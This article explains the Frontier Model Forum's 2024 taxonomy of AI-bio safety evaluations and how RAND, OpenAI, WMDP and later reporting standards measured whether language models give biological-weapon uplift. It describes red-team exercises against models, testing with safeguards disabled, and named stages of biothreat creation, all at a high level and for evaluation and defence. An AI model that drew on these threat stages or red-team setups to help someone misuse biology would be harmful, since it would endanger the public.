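# The Frontier Model Forum's Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations

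## Why AI developers wanted a common vocabulary for biological testing (2023 to 2024)

The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* is a short issue brief that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, published on 20 December 2024. An AI-bio safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do in biology to judge whether the model could contribute to serious harm, for example by helping someone develop a biological weapon. The brief sorts these evaluations by method and by the capability they test. Such evaluations were new, and of the eighteen public documents listed in the brief's appendix as describing or mentioning one, fifteen date from 2024. The list is not meant to be exhaustive.

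### The Forum and its work on biology

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023. In a joint announcement, posted by Google as *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), they promised to advance technical evaluations and benchmarks and to build a public library of solutions to support industry standards. Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dates in the Forum's *Updates*, so the Forum had six members at the time of the brief. To join, a firm must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The member companies therefore wanted a common vocabulary for tests of their own products, although experts from outside these firms also contributed to the brief.

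The brief came out of the Forum's AI-Bio workstream, which aims to develop shared understandings of threat models, safety evaluations and mitigations, and common approaches to thresholds, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* page. A threat model specifies who might cause harm, with what resources and by what route, such as a lone amateur working from published instructions or a well-funded laboratory trying to design something new. Mitigations, or safeguards, are measures that reduce misuse, such as trained refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) later classified them. A threshold marks the level of capability at which a model may need closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards. A developer needs an evaluation to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and some threat model to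 design a sensible evaluation.

Unlike most software tests, biological tests can create an information hazard (a risk that arises from spreading true information) when they are described in detail. The Frontier Model Forum therefore publishes on the subject only after domain experts have reviewed the material. Its March 2025 brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, adds the related concern of attention hazards, where a report may alert people to a kind of misuse they had not considered. Developers disclose their tests mainly in the model reports (also called system cards or model cards) that they publish with a new model, and they leave out much of the detail. Readers who cannot see the questions have to rely on the name the developer gives the test, and in 2024 those names had no agreed meaning.

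### Knowledge, uplift and laboratory skill

AI developers wanted a common vocabulary partly because "biological risk" covers several measurable things. One is uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's performance beyond what existing tools provide. A model may contain extensive biological knowledge and still give little uplift to someone who could have found the same information with a search engine.

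A good written answer may still not lead to a working experiment, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, practical know-how that is hard to learn from written instructions. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, note that definitions of the term vary, and they distinguish the physical skill that people acquire only by doing. That skill can be tested in a wet lab, where people work with physical biological materials, but mostly not in silico, i.e. entirely on a computer.

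Three studies from the first months of 2024 show how far apart the measurements lay.

### Three studies of early 2024

RAND, an American policy research institute, published the first of them in January. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* whether the large language models of summer 2023, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, helped people plan an attack. The question had some urgency because of an executive order that President Joseph Biden had issued in October 2023. The order, since rescinded, required developers of the most advanced systems to test whether those systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the findings to the government.

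The RAND researchers ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of the adversary. Twelve teams of three took on four scenarios. In each scenario one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet plus one of two language models, which the researchers did not name. A team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours, to write an operational plan. Four specialists in biology and four in security then rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), met for two days to argue over the highest and lowest ratings, and rated them again. The researchers combined the two kinds of rating with a geometric mean:

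viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

The formula limits how much a high score in one area can offset a low score in the other. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37, compared with a simple average of 2.88.

Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with a language model averaged 3.30. The 0.22-point difference has a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. No plan reached the satisfactory part of the scale. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models could not assist with attack planning.

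That conclusion rests on four internet-only teams and eight others. The four scored between 2.99 and 4.32, a range six times the size of the effect in question. The published test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data fit a gain of more than half a point from the models as well as they fit a sizeable loss. The researchers acknowledged this. They also added three teams with different backgrounds, and a team's makeup appeared to matter more than whether it had a model. The highest score of all, 5.24, went to a team very experienced with language models, but the researchers attributed its success in biology to careful reading of the academic literature. Its plan also had fewer graders and skipped the two-day meeting, which had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

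OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger experiment on 31 January. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and wet-lab experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4, then its leading model. Each participant worked alone on five written tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each of five stages of threat creation and made the tasks unrelated so that no participant would learn a whole process. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

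Access to GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. That result depends on the Bonferroni correction, which guards against chance findings when a study makes many comparisons. It divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of comparisons, so ten comparisons would require a p-value below 0.005. In a footnote, OpenAI concedes that total accuracy would have passed the ordinary cut-off if it had been the only outcome. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that critics objected to the correction for this reason. Their objection had merit, because the correction protects against false alarms, while OpenAI meant the study as a tripwire and says that a missed warning may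 do far more harm in this field than a false alarm.

The results have two more limitations. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary version, so the experts' larger gain may be due as much to the model as to their training. The study also involved only written tasks. When Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a joint project with OpenAI later in 2024, it noted that the earlier experiments had focused on such tasks.

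The third study involved no human participants. In March 2024, Li, Pan and colleagues released *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concerned biology and the rest cybersecurity and chemistry. (The conference version, also from 2024, has 3,668 questions, 1,273 of them on biology.) Li and colleagues objected that existing evaluations were private and covered only a narrow range of misuse, so outside researchers could neither repeat nor improve on them. Because a public test of dangerous knowledge is itself an information hazard, they asked about proxies, which are facts that lead up to hazardous knowledge, lie close to it or form a component of it. They also withheld 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive. Two smaller models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, which is some evidence that the proxies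 work.

GPT-4 answered 81.6% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would yield 25%. Li and colleagues explain that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high score is weaker evidence that a model can help. Such a model may still be unable to put its knowledge together in the right order, and some of the questions came from open papers that it had probably seen in training. The benchmark was also meant as a target for "unlearning", the removal of selected knowledge from a model. The researchers' proposed method reduced one model's biology score from 76.3% to 30.9%.

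### Why the results did not add up

GPT-4 answered four-fifths of the WMDP questions on hazardous biology correctly, but in OpenAI's experiment it gave people at most a mild advantage. These results are compatible because WMDP measures the knowledge a model contains, while the experiment measures what a person gains over using a search engine. OpenAI remarked that much dangerous material was already easy to find online.

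The two studies with human participants are more alike, but their results still cannot be combined. RAND scored whole plans by teams that had weeks to work, while OpenAI scored separate answers that took an individual 20 to 30 minutes each, so a fifth of a point on one scale has no equivalent on the other. Some of RAND's teams ran into refusals so often that they went back to ordinary searching, so their result partly reflects the safeguards. OpenAI had removed the refusals for its experts. It listed several of these differences (the unrestricted model, the larger sample, the scoring, the shorter tasks for individuals) as possible reasons why it saw a hint of uplift and RAND did not. Because the studies differed in so many ways, nobody could tell which difference was responsible.

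Descriptions of the studies also differed. Walsh's otherwise careful comparison says OpenAI tested a single threat scenario, but OpenAI describes five unrelated tasks. RAND called its work a red-team study, although it randomly assigned teams to a comparison group, as in an experiment. The Forum's appendix classifies OpenAI's study as a controlled study, meaning an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not. A review by academic and industry researchers, first circulated in the same month as the brief, lists it under red-teaming.

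*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), is the most thorough assessment of the evidence as it stood. They argue that anyone who claims that an AI model increases biological risk needs both a sound threat model, which explains how the increase would come about, and a robust method for testing it. They apply this standard to two threat models, one in which language models give people better access to information and planning, and one in which biological tools (specialised software and AI models for biological design or analysis) help to create new harmful agents.

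Peppin and colleagues found few studies of whether chatbots give would-be attackers useful information, and those studies were thinly reported. In an early exercise by Soice and colleagues, students without scientific training learned a good deal by questioning chatbots, but no group used the internet alone, so the exercise could not show uplift, meaning a gain over what the internet already offers. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without giving a sample size or making the statistical significance clear. Information is also only an early part of the route to harm. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected the information to those later steps. They found no known case of real-world harm from biological AI tools, and little experimental work on them. They recommended that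 researchers analyse the whole chain from intention to release, pay more attention to models built for biology, and make threat models precise before governments rely on the tests.

The demand for both a threat model and a test is reasonable, but the review's interpretation of the evidence is more open to dispute. Peppin and colleagues cite studies that found no significant uplift and infer that the language models of the day did not meaningfully increase risk, but experiments as small as RAND's cannot support that inference. Their summary table also describes every comparison with the internet as showing a non-significant increase, although RAND's teams did slightly worse with a model and nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the Claude 3 result was significant. They do warn readers not to take their findings as a dismissal of future risk.

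The warning was prudent because developers soon built more capable models than those the verdict covered. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025 newer models had come close to the maximum score on most public multiple-choice biology tests, including WMDP. That same month, OpenAI executives told reporters that they expected coming models to reach the company's "high" level of biological risk (Axios, *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). RAND's position, or at least that of some of its authors, also changed. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) blame inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge for a false sense of security.

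In its December 2024 brief, the Forum wrote that evaluations "can vary widely in both purpose and methodology" because the science behind them was still young. It had already issued early best practices for safety evaluations in general in July 2024, and it covered general terminology separately in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. For biology, the Forum set out to record a preliminary consensus among its members' experts and outside specialists on what kinds of test existed and what each was for. It described that shared understanding as a first step towards an effective system of evaluation.

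## What the December 2024 brief says and where it stops

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy classifies tests by method, which is how a test is designed, and by domain, which is the capability or outcome it examines. The two vary independently, so either a multiple-choice exam or a laboratory experiment may cover textbook biology or weapons.

### Three methods

A benchmark evaluation is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can use to compare models. It should be easy to repeat. Software usually grades the answers, although experts can too. Besides exams, the Forum counts capability benchmarks, in which a model may work as an agent (taking a series of actions towards a goal), and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

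In a red-team exercise, the participants, usually experts, adapt their approach to the model's replies. This helps them find risks nobody had thought to list, but it makes results hard to compare because two teams rarely ask the same questions. According to the Forum, red-teaming also puts more emphasis than benchmarking on whether existing safeguards hold up under attack. This emphasis varies in practice. Google let outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the safety filters down or off so they could also examine the model's underlying abilities, according to the model report *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

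In a controlled study, researchers usually assign participants at random to work with or without the model. The tasks may be done on a computer or in a wet lab, and the uplift is the difference in performance between the two groups.

Benchmarks and red-team exercises test the model, while controlled studies test its effect on people. Evaluators can run a benchmark unchanged on each new model, but a controlled study needs new participants every time. Its result also depends on the participants' skill, the time they have and the tools available to the comparison group, so measured uplift can fall when search engines improve, even if the model has not changed.

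### Four domains

Scientific knowledge evaluations test whether a model knows general facts and concepts, including those of biology. Scientific reasoning evaluations test whether it can do multi-step research tasks, such as reviewing literature or interpreting a graph. Hazardous biological knowledge evaluations test for the detailed knowledge needed at a particular step in creating a biological threat. Automated processes evaluations test whether a model can carry out steps of biological work by itself, on a computer or in the physical world.

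A model that can only explain a procedure falls under hazardous knowledge, while one that can perform it falls under automated processes. The Forum's category of hazardous knowledge includes the tacit knowledge people need when a step goes wrong.

The Forum separates general knowledge from hazardous knowledge, but it uses a single category for automation that covers both ordinary biological research and weapons development. A test in which a model runs a harmless experiment would have the same domain label as a test of a dangerous step, though the difference matters a good deal for judging risk.

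The Forum divides hazardous knowledge into six stages. It cites several earlier schemes as precedents, including the five stages OpenAI used in its January 2024 experiment.

| OpenAI's five stages | The Forum's six stages |
|---|---|
| Ideation | Ideation |
| (none) | Design |
| Acquisition | Acquisition |
| Magnification and formulation | Build |
| Release | Release |
| (none) | Amplify |

The Forum's addition of a design stage widens the scheme to cover new or enhanced threats. OpenAI had said that general-purpose AI might contribute to biological threats by giving more people access to known ones or by helping to create new ones, and it built its experiment around access.

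The Forum merges magnification and formulation into a single stage, build, which loses some detail. The loss would have been small in OpenAI's experiment, because students with GPT-4 reached the level of experts who had only the internet on both tasks. A model that helped with only one of them would be harder to spot under the Forum's broader heading.

The amplify stage fits the scheme less neatly because the Forum asks how using a model could make an attack more harmful, whereas for the other five stages it asks what knowledge a model provides. A test of knowledge alone would not answer the question about amplify.

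### Safeguard evaluations and the timing of tests

Safeguard evaluations, which test what harmful help a model still gives after its developer has added protections, appear twice in the brief. The Forum lists them as a kind of benchmark, with refusal tests as the example. After describing the four domains, it adds that some domain evaluations "may also be classified as safeguard evaluations". Under the Forum's definition, red-team exercises also examine safeguards.

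The term is hard to place in the taxonomy because it describes the state of the model at the time of the test. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions on hazardous biology correctly before its developer adds safeguards, and 5 afterwards. Both tests have the same method, a benchmark, and the same domain, hazardous knowledge. But the first result shows what the model knows, and the second shows how much of that knowledge an ordinary user could get. A reader needs to know whether the safeguards were on, and neither of the Forum's two dimensions records this.

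The Forum addresses this in a remark about timing, the brief's main methodological point. It notes that many evaluations, other than safeguard evaluations, take place after post-training and before mitigations. Post-training is further training that turns a base model, which only continues a text, into an assistant that follows instructions. Testing before post-training may understate what the model can do, because the model does not yet use its knowledge well, while testing after mitigations may measure refusals instead of ability, as happened to some of RAND's teams. Because developers also teach refusals through training, testing at the right time may require a special version of the model, like the one OpenAI gave its experts.

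In the brief, the Forum describes what evaluators do but doesn't tell them what they should do. It gives firmer advice in its general *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which came out on the same day, according to the Forum's *Publications* page. The general taxonomy uses the same three methods but classifies evaluations by objective instead of domain. The objective may be to find the most a model can do (a maximal capability evaluation), to find what it still does with its safeguards on (a safeguard evaluation), or to measure uplift. The classification therefore takes into account whether the safeguards are on.

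To measure maximal capability, the Forum advises evaluators to look for the upper bound using every available means, including fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and scaffolding (software that helps a model plan or use tools). It also advises basing these tests on a specific threat model and warns against assuming an adversary with unlimited resources. The threat model determines which means are realistic. Someone who misuses a developer's online service has different options from someone who has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy) but lacks the computing power to retrain it much.

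The Forum recommends testing safeguards after fine-tuning and again whenever the training data or mitigations change, or the model is trained further, given a new tool, or built into a larger system. A good result therefore holds only for one version of a model in one setting. The biological brief describes the kinds of test that exist but leaves out most of this advice.

### The eighteen sources

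The appendix to the biological brief is a table that gives each of its 18 sources one or two method labels. The Forum labels 12 as benchmarks, 6 as red-team exercises and 6 as controlled studies, with six sources counted twice because they have two labels. Benchmarks are the most common method, and seven sources have only that label, compared with three for controlled studies and two for red-teaming.

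The two sources labeled only as red-teaming, OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and a study by Gopal and colleagues on the release of model weights, both date from 2023. All four red-team entries from 2024 carry a second label. Three are also labeled as benchmarks, and RAND's is also labeled as a controlled study. Evaluators may have begun to use red-teaming as part of a larger set of tests, but six entries are too few to establish a trend.

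The table counts documents, so its totals don't reliably show how many experiments were run. Seven of the 18 documents are developers' reports on their own models. Meta's Llama 3 family accounts for two of the six controlled-study entries, and OpenAI's o1 model appears both in OpenAI's system card and in a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes. The Forum also cautions that some sources mention an evaluation without describing it in depth, so a label may rest on a few lines in a model report.

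The Forum lists *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a 2024 paper by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, as both a benchmark and a red-team evaluation. This entry looks doubtful because Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) say in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that the paper did not include biological threats. Google's own reports give some support to that reading. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google uses the challenges from Phuong and colleagues to test cybersecurity and relies on other material for biology.

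The paper might qualify if it mentions biological evaluations in passing, since the Forum's criterion is loose. It fits in the general taxonomy, where the Forum cites it as an example of testing for maximal capability. Without it, the biological table would have 17 sources, with 11 labels for benchmarks, 5 for red-teaming and 6 for controlled studies, so the overall mix would hardly change.

The table also omits at least one clear candidate. *Gemini* (2023), the first Gemini report, describes an evaluation in which people assessed Google's models' answers to 50 adversarial biology questions, as well as a separate multiple-choice test. Counting or comparing evaluations therefore requires checking the source documents as well as the table.

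The table's lack of a domain column is a larger gap. The Forum defines four domains and six stages but never applies them to a published evaluation, so readers have to work out for themselves how the second half of the scheme is meant to work.

### Two entries classified on both dimensions

LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from the research organisation FutureHouse, is clearly a benchmark because its questions are multiple-choice. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), which describes its successor, explains that LAB-Bench used this format to make grading easier. The open-response versions of its protocol questions that OpenAI and others wrote would also be benchmarks.

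LAB-Bench's domain is mostly clear too. The tasks include finding information in papers and databases, reading figures and tables, working with genetic sequences, and planning molecular cloning, which means copying and combining pieces of DNA. Several of these match the Forum's own examples of scientific reasoning. The protocol questions are harder to classify. In each, a model must troubleshoot a laboratory procedure that contains an error, and the Forum mentions troubleshooting under hazardous knowledge. But the procedures come from ordinary research, so scientific reasoning seems the better label.

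Google nevertheless used the questions on protocols, cloning and sequences in its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It reasons in *Gemini 2.5* that the kind of information in these questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so a model that fails them is less likely to be dangerous. One evaluator can therefore use the questions to measure research skill while another uses them as a warning sign. The Forum's definition of domain covers what a test examines, but the Forum has no separate term for what an evaluator infers from the result.

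RAND's study is harder to classify, starting with its method. Both of the Forum's labels fit, one because the teams played attackers and the other because the study had a comparison group. In Google's outside testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro, experts also played attackers in a set scenario and produced a plan, which others graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. But Google doesn't describe a group that worked without the model, so its exercise counts only as red-teaming and cannot measure uplift.

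The two methods also make conflicting demands on a study. Mouton and colleagues defend red-teaming as a way to imitate the creativity of real attackers, and they warn that too much standardisation leads to defences that work only against expected threats. A red team therefore benefits from members with different backgrounds and approaches. In a controlled comparison, those differences are noise that can hide the model's effect, so Mouton and colleagues recommend more teams and more uniform skills for future work. A study with both labels has to compromise between these demands, and readers cannot tell from the labels alone how it did so.

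Of the four domains, hazardous biological knowledge fits RAND's study best, but incompletely. The teams wrote whole plans, so no single stage applies. Half of each plan's score was for operational feasibility, which depends partly on logistics and security, and none of the domains specifically covers those. The Forum also describes each domain as a property of a model (what it knows, can work out, can provide or can do alone), whereas RAND scored plans that people had written. The general taxonomy fits such a study more easily because it treats uplift as an objective in its own right.

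### Stated limits and others

The Forum calls its consensus preliminary and says the categories reflect the current state of evaluations for large language models. The taxonomy includes biological tools only where a language model might help someone use them, so it does not cover direct tests of those tools. The Forum also expects evaluators to need new kinds of tests that fit none of the categories.

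The brief also acknowledges that it does not yet map specific threat models onto the taxonomy. The Forum names this as its next step and expects it to expose gaps in existing tests. Until then, an evaluator can use the taxonomy to describe a test without saying whose actions the test is supposed to represent. Four months after the brief, the Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) described threat modelling as a process that underpins such assessments, so by that account the brief left out part of what they depend on.

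The brief leaves other limits unstated. Its taxonomy has no dimension for the type of actor, although the same answer might greatly help an amateur and be useless to a state laboratory. OpenAI recruited experts and students separately for this reason, and Mouton and colleagues wrote scenarios for attackers as different as a doomsday cult and a private military company. Ackerman and colleagues later made the neglect of actors one of their main complaints about existing benchmarks.

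The brief also contains no criteria for quality. It classifies a controlled study the same way whether the study has ten participants or a thousand, and a benchmark the same way even after its answers have leaked into a model's training data. This is reasonable for a taxonomy, which sorts tests by type. It becomes a problem only if readers assume a test was done well because it uses a respected method.

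The brief gives no rule for turning test results into a level of risk. The Forum addressed thresholds separately in May 2025, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*. Meanwhile, developers used their own rules. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than earlier Gemini models on every multiple-choice benchmark in Google's chemical and biological tests. Google still concluded that the model had not reached its critical level for these risks, mainly because experts who read its longer answers found that it did not consistently get a user past the most difficult steps. A developer that gave the benchmark scores more weight could reach the opposite conclusion while describing every test in the same terms.

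## How evaluators and biosecurity researchers used it from 2025

Researchers have cited the brief and built their own work around a definition or a list of stages taken from it. Nobody appears to have published a full-length review of the taxonomy. The citations show that researchers found the brief convenient to refer to, but they don't show whether those researchers agreed with it.

### What evaluators should make public

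The Frontier Model Forum was the first to build on its own brief, publishing *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* on 18 March 2025. The paper sorts the information from an evaluation into three levels of disclosure. The Forum recommends that evaluators publish the research question, general method, participants' backgrounds, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations. It recommends sharing full threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretations only with trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers. The third level, private disclosure, covers training data, private datasets and specific weaknesses in a model. This information should go only to people who need it for a decision, usually the developer, an evaluator or a security agency.

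The Forum uses the taxonomy's vocabulary at the public level, where it wants each report to state whether the test was a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a controlled trial. In December "domain" had meant the capability under test, but in March "scientific domain" meant a field such as virology or epidemiology.

Several items can move to a stricter level if the results are alarming. When a model crosses a threshold, the Frontier Model Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. The public would then see more detail about reassuring results than about alarming ones. Some experts argued for extra openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need the detail to check the claim.

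The experts also disagreed about whether evaluators should publish details of model enhancements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding. Many wanted them published, but the Forum found too little agreement and assigned them to trusted networks. It suggested that a public report could still give the hours spent on enhancement or a general principle, such as the use of tools. A low score means little if the evaluators barely tried to raise it, but a description of what worked could help someone misuse the model. Publishing the hours is a compromise, since readers can see how long the evaluators spent on enhancement but can't judge the quality of their work.

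### The missing map of threat models

In its December 2024 brief, the Frontier Model Forum promised to map specific threat models onto the taxonomy. As of September 2026, its list of publications included no such mapping and no revised taxonomy.

The closest public substitute is the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, from May 2025. It centres on one threat model that the members' safety frameworks share in some form, in which a person with limited scientific training obtains, produces or deploys a biological threat with a model's help. In an appendix, the Forum recommends red-teaming with experts to test whether a model can generate or assess ideas, uplift studies to test whether it helps non-experts troubleshoot procedures, and benchmarks to test whether it can carry out research by itself. The document refers readers to the taxonomy for more on these tests. It leaves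 other threat models to future work, and its list of abilities has no counterpart to the amplify stage.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) describes two broad dangers: AI may let less skilled people use advanced biology and skilled people do greater harm. It discusses expert and non-expert actors separately but does not connect them to the taxonomy's methods or domains.

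The reporting tiers may explain the gap. A complete mapping would contain full threat models, which the Forum reserves for trusted networks, so its members may have made a mapping and kept it among themselves. The Forum has not said this, and it would not fully explain the gap, because the thresholds brief shows that the Forum could discuss a threat model publicly in general terms.

### The six stages as a description of risk

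Shanghai AI Lab, which is outside the Forum, partly developed such a mapping in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), a July report on 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. The report adopts the brief's six stages, citing the Forum, but uses them to describe how harm might come about, whereas the Forum had used them to sort tests. It also adds four kinds of actor, from novices with basic equipment at home to groups with hundreds of researchers.

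The Lab then chose two abilities to test: expert-level knowledge and reasoning, which it considers most relevant to ideation and design, and laboratory troubleshooting, which it considers most relevant to the build stage. It also lists who could benefit from each ability. For instance, troubleshooting should help novices significantly, while expert-level reasoning should mainly help people who already have training. These are experts' hypotheses, which the Lab did not test on people.

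Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that human uplift studies would measure the risk most directly, but it used automated benchmarks as proxies to set a preliminary risk level and show where closer study was worthwhile. Neither of the two abilities it tested belongs mainly to acquisition, release or amplification, so those three stages, half of the total, had no test designed around them. The Lab also left out autonomous biological research because it found no standard benchmark for it, although the Forum had given that ability its own domain, automated processes.

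The Lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. No model crossed a red line, but the Lab could not rule out that most of them were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It said that firmer claims would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. This caution was justified because the Lab had only benchmark scores.

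The taxonomy's stages did not become standard even among Forum members. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, quotes OpenAI, a Forum member, describing tests that follow OpenAI's own five stages.

### A checklist for model reports

The taxonomy gives evaluators a name for a test, but readers of a model report also need to know how the developer ran it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) proposed a standard for reporting this. Its authors come mainly from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; GovAI, an AI governance research group; and Stanford University. A footnote directs readers to the Forum's brief for a taxonomy of methods.

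STREAM covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological abilities. Its criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | What a model report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat model in question, the results that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | The number and type of questions, the origin of the grading criteria, and how people or software graded the answers |
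| Model elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards active during the test, and the techniques used to draw out its best performance |
| Model performance | Typical scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | How human participants did on the test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | The conclusion about risk, the evidence that would have overturned it, forecasts, the time allowed for review before release, and any disagreements |

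The elicitation group calls for more detail than the taxonomy, which can label a test as a safeguard evaluation but does not cover which safeguards were active. It also calls for more than the Forum's reporting tiers, since the Forum would keep details of model enhancements out of public reports. McCaslin and colleagues address this conflict by letting a developer omit sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body confirms in the report that it has seen them.

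STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is. A developer could score well by fully describing a poor benchmark, although readers could then see that it was poor.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), by Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, applied it to that spring's reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, which leaves 23 to meet. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by at least one report for at least one test, and no report met the other seven.

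Those totals combine the best parts of all three reports, and no single test did as well. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

None of the three reports gave a sample benchmark question, full details of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Omitting full elicitation details is in line with the advice of the Forum, to which all three companies belong. But the Forum had recommended in March, four weeks before the first report appeared, that reports on benchmarks include one sample question, with hazardous details removed if necessary.

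The Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark on laboratory troubleshooting, shows why such details matter. The o3 report used a version in which a model picks one correct answer. On that version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggests no progress. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which a model must find every correct answer. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The Forum's labels do not distinguish the two versions because both are benchmarks in the same domain.

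In the other case, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. Google's report therefore showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached the level of experts.

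The comparison is limited because its authors had helped to write the standard, judged some criteria subjectively, and chose companies that already disclosed more than most. They sent their assessments to the companies before finalising them. They had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time.

A recent external test supports that impression. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) lists the dates on which SecureBio had access to OpenAI's model and the safeguards active in each version. In one test, an early version without the external filters rarely refused the requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, as had every version with the full safeguards. These results would look contradictory without the list of safeguards.

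### Objections to existing benchmarks

The most detailed criticism came from the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, a project by the research firm Nemesys Insights. The Forum's AI Safety Fund supported the project, according to the Forum's June 2025 update, *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*. The fund also supported SecureBio's virology test. The Nemesys project's use of the brief is therefore weak evidence that the taxonomy had spread beyond groups connected to the Forum.

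In the first of three papers, from December 2025, Ackerman and colleagues quote the brief's definition of a benchmark and then make three objections to existing benchmarks. Although they don't direct these objections at the taxonomy, each can also be used to check it.

They argue first that benchmarks scatter their questions over many topics. A model might fail three-quarters of the questions, but the quarter it gets right could add up to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task, and the low score would then understate the risk. Scores can also overstate the risk, because if twenty questions depend on the same skill, one small improvement in the model may count twenty times.

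The brief offers a partial remedy, since evaluators could group questions by the Forum's six stages and report a score for each. But a stage such as "build" contains many tasks, and the Forum does not explain how success at one stage affects the next. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark for AI agents, adopts the principle that tasks should correspond to steps along one path to harm, so that evaluators can estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. For example, a model that succeeds at each of six steps 90% of the time would complete all six only about 53% of the time, if the steps were independent.

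The objection about actors applies fully to the taxonomy, which has no dimension for them. Ackerman and colleagues emphasize low-skilled attackers, who in their view are more likely than capable groups to attempt an attack and have more to gain from a model's help. These attackers are also hard to test for because their questions may look just like a harmless beginner's. The researchers therefore had eight people with little or no technical background in biology write questions alongside seven experts. By August 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which cites the first Biothreat Benchmark paper, had proposed a classification of actors.

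The third objection is that benchmarks neglect tasks that are not strictly biological, such as choosing a target or avoiding discovery. The brief partly addresses this, since its amplify stage includes social manipulation and its acquisition stage includes some practical obstacles to obtaining materials. It does not cover target selection or secrecy throughout a plot. Ackerman and colleagues include both, but they removed questions that would apply to any kind of terrorism, so an evaluator who used only their questions could still miss a model's help with general operational tasks.

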